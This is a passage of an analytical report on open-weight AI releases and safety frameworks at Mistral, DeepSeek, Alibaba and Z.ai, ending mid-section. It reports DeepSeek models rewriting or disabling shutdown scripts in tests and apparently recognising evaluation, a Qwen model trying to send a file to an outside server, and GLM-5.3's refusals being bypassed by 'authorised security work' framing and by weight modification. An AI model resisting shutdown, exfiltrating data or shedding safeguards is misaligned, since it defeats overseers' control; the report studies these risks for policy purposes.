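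In the three weeks before the weights came out, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version of the model with less moderation and more cyber capability. This testing gave the staged release a safety purpose. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral conceded that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly.

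But before the tests were finished, Mistral had announced when it would publish the weights, and it named no result that would make it withhold them. It also used the delay to train the model for three more weeks, which iXBT credits with better coding, better cyber defence and more efficient reasoning. The delay therefore served the product as well as safety. A capability threshold would have required Mistral to say in advance which findings would stop the release.

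The main safety figure Mistral published with the weights is a refusal rate of 96.6%, which it called the highest among open models. news.at describes this as the share of malicious cyber requests that the model refused, while iXBT describes it as an average over three tests of harmful requests in general (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). Either way, the figure is for the model as released, and neither account gives a result for a retrained copy. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, the model's refusals almost disappeared.

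On its own service, Mistral adjusts the safeguards using data from live monitoring. It also offers partners such as Orange Cyberdefense a specialised variant.

### Open weights under the AI Act

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a model counts as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. Above 10²⁵, regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

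Developers of any general-purpose model have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source models from the first two. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

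The relief does not extend to models with systemic risk, as the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also states. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act also treats openness as a possible source of risk. Mondaq notes that the Act's list of factors affecting systemic risk includes how a developer releases a model and whether others can remove the safeguards.

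Large 4 might not qualify for the open-source relief in any case, because its licence significantly restricts use and distribution. Anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to others needs a separate commercial licence, whereas Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

Whether Large 4 belongs to the systemic-risk group matters more. news.at could not find the model's classification in the company's documents, but a rough calculation suggests that it belongs to the group. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for this hardware, together they would reach the limit of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. But Mistral has not said how long the training took, and Mensch says it needed only a fraction of the computing power some competitors use. A developer above the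 limit can also try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The requirement for a safety framework comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself does not mention safety frameworks. Mistral has signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while Meta has refused. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties for models with systemic risk, and four of those duties are relevant to open weights.

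| Subject | What the company must do | How it applies to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (Commitment 1) | Define levels of risk and the safeguards each requires; give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it | No exemption |
| Safety (Commitment 5) | Use safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks, including hostile retraining, given how it releases the model | Harder to meet, because anyone can retrain the model |
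| Security (Commitment 6) | Protect the weights against theft and unauthorised release | Ends once the weights are public; never applies if the model is less capable than one that people can already download |
| Publication (Commitment 10) | Publish a summary of the framework where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | No exemption for open weights as such |

The third row contains a form of marginal risk. If a stronger model is already available for download, a thief gains little by stealing a weaker one, so its developer need not guard it. Mistral says Chinese open models are ahead of Large 4 on a general index of ability, which suggests that the company may have had no duty to secure the weights even before it published them. But Mistral also claims the best score of any model on one vulnerability test, which is the comparison that matters to a thief interested in hacking.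 The company would have to decide whether a model that is weaker overall but stronger at one dangerous task counts as less capable.

This exemption covers only security. A developer behind the frontier must still have a framework, test its model and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code's examples of safeguards also include staged access, such as keeping the weights private at first, so the drafters anticipated a schedule like Mistral's October one.

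The last row matters most to the public. The Code requires a signatory with a systemic-risk model to submit its whole framework to the AI Office, but the company only has to publish a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to publish even the summary if all its models are about as safe as, or safer than, models that have already met certain conditions.

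Mistral could therefore have a framework that it has shown only to the AI Office. If so, it may be complying with European law while breaking its Seoul promise to publish one. If it has no framework and Large 4 poses systemic risk, it is breaking the Code as well. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case. The Commission can now demand documents and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but these powers do not by themselves inform the public, because a company can satisfy the Commission in private.

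### Why is there still no framework?

Cost is a weak explanation for Mistral's silence. The company raised three billion euros in September 2026, and heise's *Mistral AI* reports that it borrowed another 830 million dollars for a data centre near Paris. Drafting a framework would also be cheap, because Mistral could start from METR's (2025) template, which combines the Code's requirements with California's.

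If a threshold kept Mistral from publishing a model's weights, the company could still sell the model. It could host the model and also supply the weights under contract to banks and governments that want to run it themselves. But Mistral would lose something valuable, because it sells independence from American providers, and customers may trust that independence more when the weights are public and no one can withdraw them.

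European law further weakens the cost argument. If Large 4 poses systemic risk, Mistral must define risk levels and safeguards whether or not it publishes them. Keeping them private lets it avoid only public scrutiny, because journalists and rivals cannot compare its releases with rules they have not seen. This part of the cost argument fits Mistral best, because a company could want to avoid such scrutiny, especially an open-weight developer, whose safeguards anyone can test.

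Mensch's views offer a simpler explanation. He thinks that talk of catastrophe serves his competitors, so he has little reason to publish a document about catastrophe, and doing so might seem to concede their point. His scepticism does not explain why Mistral signed the commitments, but signing required very little at the time because the document was not due until later.

Cybersecurity is harder to explain this way, because Mistral agrees that the danger is real. A framework with a strict cyber threshold would require refusals or restricted access once a model became good enough at attacks. That would conflict with how Mistral sells Large 4, which it advertises as a model that does the work others refuse. Part of the conflict would remain even if Mistral stopped publishing weights, because a hosted Large 4 that refused to reproduce vulnerabilities would also lose that selling point.

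Mistral could still have written a framework around that position, for instance by setting a high or relative cyber threshold, as Meta did in 2025, or by limiting the most capable variants to vetted defenders. It already does roughly the latter with partners such as Orange Cyberdefense. Open release may make publishing a framework somewhat less attractive to Mistral, but its leaders' scepticism and its sales pitch to security teams account for more of the delay.

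## DeepSeek and Alibaba: no framework for open or closed models

DeepSeek and Alibaba made no commitment in Seoul, so they had no deadline for publishing a safety framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised both to publish a full one. Its reviewers gave DeepSeek an F and Alibaba a D- in this area, and credited even those grades mostly to Chinese regulation. Neither company had answered the institute's survey.

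DeepSeek then published a framework on 3 December 2026, while reaffirming its commitment to open weights. There is still no public sign of one from Alibaba, which had launched a new flagship model two weeks earlier and kept its weights private. If open release were the main obstacle to publishing a framework, Alibaba would have been more likely than DeepSeek to publish one.

### Why DeepSeek publishes its weights

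DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which also funds it. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) says users liked R1 and V3, another DeepSeek model, because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better.

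Meinhardt and colleagues found that researchers at Chinese labs value open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Many also argue that a large community of outside developers helps improve the models. When labs succeed with open release, other companies come under pressure to do the same. The chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models, but Baidu opened the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

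DeepSeek similarly argues in its December 2026 policy that open weights speed up academic research, encourage economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

It is unclear how much DeepSeek earns from its app and API. It has no cloud business, and has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies were using localised versions of its models, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite.

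Demand for hosted DeepSeek models is high. In the week after its release on 17 October 2026, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But usage is a poor guide to DeepSeek's income, because other companies can host its open-weight models and keep what customers pay.

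A rule that kept weights private would probably hurt DeepSeek more than Alibaba. DeepSeek could still sell access, but it would lose much of what made it popular, and unlike Alibaba, it has no large cloud business to make up for the loss.

### What DeepSeek disclosed before its framework

DeepSeek published a technical report on R1 two days after launch. A peer-reviewed version later appeared in *Nature*, with a 12-page safety report. The safety report was useful to people deciding how to deploy R1 but came too late to affect the original release.

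DeepSeek also tested its models privately. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the company had evaluated them for "frontier risks" (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*). The newspaper noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not publish the results of such tests.

When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the system card (a document describing the model) did not mention any pre-release safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that skipping the tests would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that the company might have run them without saying so. The article said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but raised the concern that a later model would be, and that nobody outside DeepSeek would know whether the company had checked.

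The research firm SemiAnalysis found that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models, or about 31, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. Many of these developers publish weights, so the figure cannot show whether open release or something else they have in common explains the missing results.

The most detailed evidence on a DeepSeek model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed on the payment in advance. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings.

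Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails, which are protections that a hosting company can place around it. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under attacks that adapted to its defences. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether it would allow itself to be shut down, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

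These differences roughly measure the protection a company gives up by publishing its weights. The true loss could be larger, because Concordia AI worked through an API and did not retrain the model, which a determined attacker could do.

The shutdown results should be read with some caution because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money from DeepSeek, had the same problem with V4.1 Flash-1017. That model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown.

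Both groups found that DeepSeek's newer models were safer than earlier ones in several respects. But when Concordia AI published its results, DeepSeek still had no public rule for which results would lead it to keep a model's weights private.

### The December framework

A week later, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will compare each new model, area by area, with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and assign it to one of three tiers.

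| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
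| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, written internal records, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company refers to categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek will not release an L3 model if it finds the risk unacceptable.

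DeepSeek must approve hosted access and open weights separately. It could therefore offer a model on its website without letting anyone download it. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek has not yet announced that it will close any particular model.

These rules support the cost argument's central claim that a dangerous ability can restrict an open release more than a hosted one. But they also show that a company that depends on open release can publish such rules.

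DeepSeek reduced the burden of its thresholds by defining them relative to other models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 65, which makes it L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer.

The tier summaries require a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. So if a rival had already published a model beyond one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one after only the standard assessment. A rule that every model must stay below the red lines, whatever its tier, would close this gap.

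Concordia AI's results suggest that the policy would not have restricted V4 Pro 0813. The model was less capable than the best open-weight systems in all the risk areas tested, including cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, so it would probably have been rated L1 in each. DeepSeek's own rating might differ, since the company would choose the tests.

The policy might have been more burdensome a year earlier. DeepSeek claimed in December 2025 that V3.2 was only slightly behind the top American models. If it was equally strong in the risk areas, it could have reached L2, which would have required a red-line analysis before the company published the weights. This fits the idea that open-weight developers publish thresholds when they expect few constraints from them. But DeepSeek could have adopted relative thresholds in 2025 too, and L2 would have required more work without ruling out a release.

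DeepSeek also left itself considerable discretion. Its ethics committee must have at least seven members from teams that include management, product and operations, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary. The teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases. But the safety records for an L3 model are internal, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

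TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test candidates for open release without its online service's safeguards. This test is weaker than the ones OpenAI and Meta describe for open weights because it shows how the original weights behave on someone else's computer, but not what a retrained copy could do. TechNode says the test applies to all open-weight candidates, but IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists it only under L2.

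Future model cards must list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and give its reasons for releasing the model. This should make it easier to check whether the company follows its own rules. DeepSeek will also review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

### Alibaba closes its flagship

Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, from small ones that run on ordinary devices to some of its largest. "Max" models are the top of the range, but their weights are not necessarily closed. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, it said it would publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

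Its successor, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November without open weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, describes this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Developers can use the model through Alibaba's API and apps. On 4 December, Alibaba released open weights for Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode. Its name indicates 35 billion parameters, about 1.5% of the flagship's 2.4 trillion.

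Alibaba had already decided to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private, so a framework covering only that model would not have stopped the company from publishing any weights it wanted to publish. Open release therefore cannot explain why Qwen4-Max has no published framework.

By early December, Alibaba had kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private for only a few weeks, far short of the year after which the lack of a framework would be strong evidence. Alibaba may be preparing one, or it may want to keep the option of opening the model later. If it published a framework stating that Qwen4-Max was safe only with hosted safeguards, releasing the weights next summer would be awkward.

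Alibaba sold hosted access to Qwen before November and could have written a framework for that service alone. DeepSeek could have done the same before December 2026. The main difficulty is that both companies often offered the same model as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. If DeepSeek had declared a hosted model too dangerous without server-side filters, readers would have asked why anyone could download it. A framework limited to hosted access would not have formally restricted open weights, but it would still have raised this question.

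### What a withheld release would cost Alibaba

Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, and open Qwen models help it find customers. A developer can download a small Qwen model for free, build a product around it, and later rent computing power or a larger model from Alibaba. The company also sells Qwen as part of business software and promotes it as an "AI operating system".

Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis of its main language model. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that such government adoption may bring Alibaba's cloud more business from across Southeast Asia, but they caution that it is uncertain how profitable these strategies will be.

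Qwen has a very large user base. In September 2025, it overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. By November 2026, it was the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

Most of this would survive if a framework required Alibaba to keep one flagship model closed. Its smaller open models could still attract developers, while customers who needed the best model would have to use Alibaba's service. Closing the flagship would also help Alibaba commercially, because rival cloud companies cannot sell access to weights they do not have. Alibaba would lose some customers who insist on running the strongest model on their own machines, and they could switch to Moonshot's Kimi or another open-weight family.

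Alibaba accepted these losses in November without a published framework requiring it to, so it should be able to bear the losses from a promise to withhold the weights of a dangerous flagship. The argument that it would lose too much is more plausible for its smaller open models, which attract more developers, but those are also less likely to cross a threshold.

### Safeguards without a threshold

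Alibaba did publish safety claims with Qwen4-Max, according to *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026). The company said it kept training data that teaches the model to find and repair software flaws, and removed data meant to improve its skill at attacks. It also said it checked for security problems while training the model to write software, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

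Alibaba's own experts concluded that Qwen4-Max had become much better at cyber defence and safer against offensive use, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). The company also said its internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks.

That last claim is similar to the finding a safety framework would require before release. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a worse result would have delayed Qwen4-Max or only made the announcement more cautious.

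Alibaba therefore worked on safeguards that stay with downloaded weights, but kept the model closed. It may have doubted that the safeguards would last, or wanted to be the only seller. It may also have developed the safeguards partly for the smaller Qwen4 models it planned to open.

Alibaba had reason to expect scrutiny after the Canadian developer Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Kiến Thức reports that two Chinese rivals, Tencent and Moonshot, had also announced limits on their models' offensive cyber abilities. These limits were meant to make the models less dangerous, which can reduce the need to withhold weights, but they do not show the public when the companies would withhold them.

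### Different obligations in China

A Chinese company can lack a framework without having ignored its obligations. Chinese rules have so far mainly concerned public online services within the country, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had made their own safety promises by January 2025. These rules and promises differ from the Seoul promise to publish thresholds for severe risks, so a comparison with Western signatories may partly reflect what each company was asked to do.

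Official attention to severe risks has since grown. In September 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee warned in its safety guidance that the most powerful models might get around safeguards and resist shutdown. Actualno links DeepSeek's policy to this change in attitude. European law could also have played a part, since the policy's title uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk". Either influence could explain the timing of DeepSeek's policy, but both also apply to Alibaba, which has a larger international business and has not yet published a framework.

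## Z.ai: delayed weights and a framework written for open release

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 under its Chinese name, Zhipu, and missed the February 2025 deadline for a safety framework. Unlike Alibaba, it kept publishing the weights of its flagship models. In August 2026 it held back the weights of one flagship for two weeks on safety grounds. In November it published a risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, which describes when a developer should delay a release.

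### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. The Next Web reported that SaferAI put the model a few months behind two leading American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in that evaluation. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." By that reasoning, an attacker may get more from a slightly weaker model that always helps than from a stronger one that declines.

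CAISI (2026), the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. The model helped with developing cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws), though it was relatively resistant to manipulative prompts. These findings are compatible with SaferAI's, because a model can keep refusing the requests its developer trained it to refuse and still help with exploit development as if it were ordinary programming. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

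Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from TechCrunch, which first reported SaferAI's results. Outsiders could not tell what finding, if any, would have stopped the release.

The model also helped defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used it to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after the guardrails on leading American models had blocked the work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

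### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks. The company said it wanted to strengthen its safeguards first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not intended the jump in the model's ability to turn those vulnerabilities into attacks.

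The table gives Z.ai's published scores. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws. The other two tests measure progress towards a working attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
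| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Baptista and Chen noted for Reuters that nobody outside the company had verified these results at launch. They also described the Anthropic model as Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without cyber safeguards.

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is about ten of 1,507 tasks in a single run, so it is better read as a tie. GLM-5.3 improved much more over GLM-5.2, more than doubling the older model's score on ExploitBench and completing more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks, but it stayed well behind the two American models on both.

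All of this improvement came from further training of the base model Z.ai had already used for GLM-5.2. A company that tested for dangerous abilities only when it built a new base model would have missed the improvement.

Z.ai gave different groups access in stages:

- Selected launch partners, including security companies, used the model first, in controlled environments.
- Subscribers and API customers could use the hosted model before the weights came out.
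- Only verified users in a "trusted access" programme would get its most sensitive cyber functions.
- From 28 August, anyone could download the weights.

The last two stages seem hard to reconcile. Z.ai can restrict the sensitive functions to verified users on its own servers, but if the published weights include the same abilities, an unverified user can download them. Z.ai could avoid this by keeping a more capable version for its partners, but if it only filtered requests to the hosted model, the restriction has been mostly ineffective since 28 August. Z.ai acknowledged in its launch post that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

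Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release. He saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks. Wagner had a connection to Z.ai through his employer, which published the framework with the company three months later.

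### What changed before the weights came out?

Z.ai described three kinds of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy. If the two weeks of work made the open release safer, it did so mainly by improving the model's refusals, or by showing through tests that the danger was smaller than Z.ai had feared.

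The company has not shown which of these happened. The model card describes the conditions of its performance tests in detail, including time limits and software versions, but gives no refusal rates or findings from the security partners. It also does not compare the model of 14 August with the one Z.ai released on 28 August.

Z.ai announced an approximate release date before it had finished its assessments, and it published no threshold for keeping the weights private. It promised to complete the assessments, but not to make the release depend on the results. Mistral followed much the same schedule with Large 4 in October.

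Even if the model hardly changed, the delay may have given defenders a head start. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). Z.ai also offered to audit selected open-source projects and to give their maintainers access for defensive work. Each flaw maintainers fix before the release is one fewer for attackers to find with the weights. But two weeks is a short time to fix widely used software and get the fixes installed.

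Withholding the flagship's weights was a weaker precaution because Z.ai released a smaller model with some of the same skills, apparently while the flagship's weights were still withheld. The smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters to the flagship's 753 billion, and its weights were released under the permissive MIT licence. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40, and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

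Z.ai attached a safety condition to the larger model, GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, but GLM-5.3's licence requires some companies with revenue above a set amount to pass a security review by Z.ai if they sell access to the model. The review could restore some checks on customers who use the model through a large hosting company, but not on anyone who runs a private copy.

The delay probably cost Z.ai little, because for two weeks only Z.ai and its partners offered its best model, and it could charge for access. A permanent ban on publishing weights would have hurt it more. Robert Lea, an analyst quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), called Z.ai's commercial footing "completely unsustainable" and expected growing use of AI agents to increase its losses. Hosting is most of Z.ai's business, but a company that loses money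 on hosting may still depend on the attention that free weights bring.

### Tests after the release

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, about four months behind the American frontier on CAISI's combined cyber tests. The comparison included some American models that only vetted users could access.

Anthropic published its own tests around the end of September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai's score of 54.4% is much higher because it includes credit for partial progress towards an attack.

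GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request, but when Anthropic's testers presented it as authorised security work, the model engaged 64% of the time. The testers also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Other developers published their own modified versions within days of the release.

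Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Z.ai and have an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would speed up cyber threats. But Anthropic said its findings on capability broadly matched CAISI's, and OpenAI's own open model also lost its refusals when OpenAI retrained it.

GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits, so the test results of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, are a poor guide to what the next open model could do. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, which had given some reason to think the alarm was exaggerated.

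These tests show that the safeguards Z.ai could leave in GLM-5.3 were weak against anyone willing to modify the weights, despite any improvements from its two weeks of work. They do not prove that releasing the model was a mistake, since defenders can use the same abilities.

### Four dimensions of a threshold

Tse and colleagues published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November, with five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. It adapts the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which mostly assumes that a developer can control access to its model, monitor how people use it and withdraw it. The new framework identifies, stage by stage, where the earlier guidance depends on that control and suggests what developers can do without it. It covers only models near the frontier in dangerous areas, so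 that ordinary open releases don't require the extra work.

They set a threshold by considering four things together:

1. **Deployment environment:** where and under what rules people use the model. A hosting company can enforce the same settings for everyone. People who download weights may put them in a hospital, a bank or a private project with no oversight.
2. **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
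3. **Enabling capability:** the abilities that make a harmful outcome possible, especially the ones an attacker would otherwise lack.
4. **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cyber defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement instead of testing each dimension separately, and they offer no formula or scale.

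Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Resilience is especially hard to apply, because Tse and colleagues define it as that of "the receiving society" at the time of release. A company can choose the countries where it offers a hosted model, but published weights reach all countries, including poorly defended ones. A cautious developer would have to consider the least resilient society an attacker could target, but Tse and colleagues do not say whether developers should do this.

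### Why open weights should cross a threshold earlier

The case for lower thresholds follows from the first two dimensions. A hosted model and an open one may have the same dangerous ability, but the open one is more likely to cause harm because nobody can limit who uses it or watch for abuse.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups who might use an open model. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and tools. Skilled developers can retrain a model on one powerful computer, professional teams can modify it more thoroughly, and the best-equipped actors have resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Ordinary users can also download models that professional teams have modified. The altered versions of GLM-5.3 that appeared within days could spread this way.

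How much extra caution an open release needs depends partly on what the developer measures. Suppose a company treats a hosted model as dangerous at a score of 50, and its new open model scores 40 as released and 55 after hostile retraining. The company could compare 55 with the original threshold, which is roughly Meta's method, or compare 40 with a lower threshold, perhaps 35, to allow for what retraining would add. The model is too dangerous by either comparison. Comparing 55 with 35 would count the retraining twice, although some reduction in the threshold would still be justified because nobody can monitor or exclude an open model's users.

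Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for the model as released, but also say developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from it. They do not explain how to combine these recommendations or how much lower the threshold should be. A company that adopted their advice would have to settle both points before it could interpret its results.

They concede that hosted models differ less from open ones in practice, because some providers let customers retrain them, which can also override their safeguards. They would also let thresholds for open models rise over time if outside researchers proved good at finding threats. A developer would then need evidence of better defences to raise a threshold, whereas the usual worry is that developers will raise thresholds merely because their rivals have become stronger.

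### Green, yellow and red zones

The thresholds sort models into three zones. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safety measures.

| Zone | What it means for an open-weight model | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for misuse | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for reporting problems |
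| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Restrict or stage the release: vetted researchers, approved downloads, or hosted access while the developer evaluates the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

Refusals that work on the original model are not enough for the green zone. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change in training methods, tools or form of release. This advice would have applied to the extra training that gave GLM-5.3 its hacking skills.

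If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer cannot suspend anything. Other companies, platforms and governments then have to limit the damage.

### What replaces user checks and monitoring

In the earlier framework, the main measures for yellow-zone models are identity checks on users, limits on what goes in and out of the API, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. All of these depend on hosting the model. Tse and colleagues move some of the work to before release and assign the rest to the companies that distribute or run the weights.

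| Control over a hosted model | What is left for open weights | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check who the users are | Hosting companies and download platforms check them | Restrictions on the original often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy |
| Filter requests and answers | Remove dangerous material from the training data; publish a filter with the weights | Users can supply the missing material or switch off the filter |
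| Monitor use | Put identifying marks in the weights or their output; look for abuse of similar hosted models; share warnings | Determined users can remove the marks, and private use remains invisible |
| Repair a flaw for everyone | Publish a new version | Each user decides whether to adopt it |

Some of the more promising ideas are still experimental. One is to train separate abilities into separate modules, so that a developer could publish a good programming model and keep its hacking module private. This would suit a model like GLM-5.3, but researchers have shown it only at small scale. Another is to encrypt the weights so that they run only with authorisation, but this technique is no more developed.

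Before training begins, developers can estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Experiments suggest that this gap widens as models grow, so a company planning a larger open model should expect to lose more protection at release than it did with its last one.

Even combined, these measures cannot cut off a user's access, as a provider can by closing an account. Tse and colleagues admit that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

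### GLM-5.3 in the zones

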